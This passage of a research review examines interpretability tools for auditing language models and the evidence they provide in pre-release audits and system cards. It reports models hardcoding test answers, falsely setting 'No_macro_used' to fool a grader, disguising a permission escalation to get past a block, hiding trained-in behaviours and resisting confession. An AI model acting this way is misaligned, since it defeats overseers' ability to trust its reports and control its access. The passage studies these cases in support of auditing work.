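Five of the tools worked on the target's internals: activation oracles, SAE labels, honesty steering, a second kind of steering, and the logit lens, which turns an activation into predictions of the next word. Whether they helped depended on how the target was trained. On models with the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned from documents, but made almost no difference if it had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the average by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

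Activation oracles were among the best of the five methods. In the most favourable group of models, they beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAE labels and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group.

Descriptions helped most with a model that had a hidden hostility to AI regulation. Ordinary chat exposed the behaviour in one of 16 runs, SAE labels in eight and activation oracles in 14. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each exposed it in 15, without access to the model's activations. None of the internal tools helped with a behaviour in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

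Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent that used it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE labels included a relevant clue, a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

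Other tools distracted the agents. Honesty steering often made the target claim faults it didn't have, and the agents investigated them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

A reviewer with a flagged transcript has an easier task in one respect, because the flag narrows down what may be wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. Stronger agents may also make better use of noisy tools than Haiku 4.5 did.

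### Two investigations of Claude Opus 4.6

The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 was more like reviewing flags, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with transcripts in which the model had done something odd.

The researchers studied five transcripts in which early versions of the model answered English questions in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the languages that the NLA's descriptions mentioned. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began writing in it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random.

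In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". This led them to suspect that a more general fault in the training data, rather than that word, had caused the switch. The half-translated training examples they found support this explanation without relying on the NLA, but retraining the model without those examples would test it more directly.

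The second investigation shows how much can depend on which tokens a reviewer chooses. A rigged tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the tool's result. The system prompt presented tool results as hidden from the user but told the model to report them accurately. A flag on this transcript could mean that the model was deceiving the user, or only that it trusted its own arithmetic.

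The description at the token where the model gave its answer referred to deception and to knowing that something was incorrect, but the descriptions at earlier tokens did not. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. A reviewer who generated a description only at the answer would probably have concluded that the deception was planned.

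The researchers checked their account by tracing which features influenced the answer. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model drew more strongly on that early result than on the tool's. This is good evidence for where 491 came from, but it doesn't test the claim about intent. That claim depends on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and a verbalizer can leave out something the activation contains.

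### What a description costs

Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit for describing every token of a transcript at around 10,000 tokens. Describing only flagged cases takes far less output. If each of the 100,000 conversations in the example has 1,000 tokens, describing every token would take 50 billion tokens of output. Describing ten tokens in each of the 1,089 flagged conversations would take about 5.4 million.

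The reviewer's time then becomes the larger problem. Ten descriptions are together five times as long as the conversation and would take a person about 15 minutes to read, or around 270 hours for 1,089 flags. Reading a list of ten feature labels for each flag, at a minute per list, would take about 18 hours. An operator would probably have a language model summarise the descriptions first, which could introduce further errors.

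Editing the prompt may be a better way to explain many flags. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that each of their prompt-editing investigations cost $1 to $2, so investigating all 1,089 flags would cost about $1,100 to $2,200. A cheaper model also produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price. Prompt editing can test whether a suspected cause matters, while a description can only suggest one. But the operator has to rerun the case many times, which is difficult if an agent has spent hours changing files or using other people's systems.

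### Trust in fluent text

None of these experiments gave human reviewers the same flagged cases with and without descriptions, so they don't measure how readily people believe a fluent but false description. The evidence on misplaced trust comes from tests of software. The reconstructor that stood in for a human reader in Denamganaï's tests was little better than chance at rejecting false claims, and descriptions sometimes misled the strong language model in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. People might accept false descriptions more or less often than these systems did.

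To test whether reviewers trust descriptions too much, researchers could divide them into three groups. One would get only the transcript, another would get the transcript with the real feature descriptions, and the third would get the transcript with descriptions altered to suggest a wrong explanation. If the third group did worse than the first, its reviewers would be trusting the descriptions too much. The researchers would also need to record how long each reviewer took, since reviewers with descriptions might do better only because they spend more time on the case.

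### How system cards use internal evidence

Anthropic uses internal evidence to interpret misbehaviour in its own models. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a system for monitoring training. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the card, the company chose SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. The system regularly sampled transcripts, flagged those in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

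This design flags a transcript when a feature exceeds its 99th-percentile threshold. That marks about one transcript in 100 for each feature, whether or not any of them contains misbehaviour, so most of the work of separating misbehaviour from false alarms has to happen in the later steps.

*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, describes a case where the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest". The label suggests an emotion, but a feature that responds to moral vocabulary would also fire on "dishonest", which anyone reading the transcript could see. According to the summary, the card also treats it as solid evidence when a verbalizer mentions a concept consistently across positions. This may be too generous, since a verbalizer can repeat its mistakes.

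In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview tried to get around a block by disguising an attempt to give itself more permissions. A reviewer could not tell from the model's output and written reasoning whether it knew that this was deceptive. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning, and concludes that the model was aware of the deception. This conclusion would be stronger with a comparison to harmless work on hidden files or permissions, which might activate some of the same features.

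Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss another case from the card in which NLA descriptions played a similar role. The model was supposed to complete a task without macros, which are reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to "True". A reviewer could see from the code that this claim was untrue. The descriptions added a possible motive, which was to mislead the grader.

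In a post about their experiments with prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, ask how much weight such findings deserve. Most case studies in system cards don't include the conclusions of a reader who saw only the transcript, so it is generally impossible to tell how much the tools added. Many of the readings are also taken after the model has acted, when its activations may represent a deception that has already happened rather than an intention to deceive.

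Claims about what a model believed often imply that the belief affected its behaviour. For example, learning that a model considered a way around its permissions legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it believed otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues accept that these tools may work better on the sophisticated behaviour in system cards than on the simple mistakes in their own tests. Until someone shows that they do, they would treat causal claims based on the tools as suggestive and, where possible, test them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest that future investigations separate what a reader can see in the transcript from what can be learned only with the tools.
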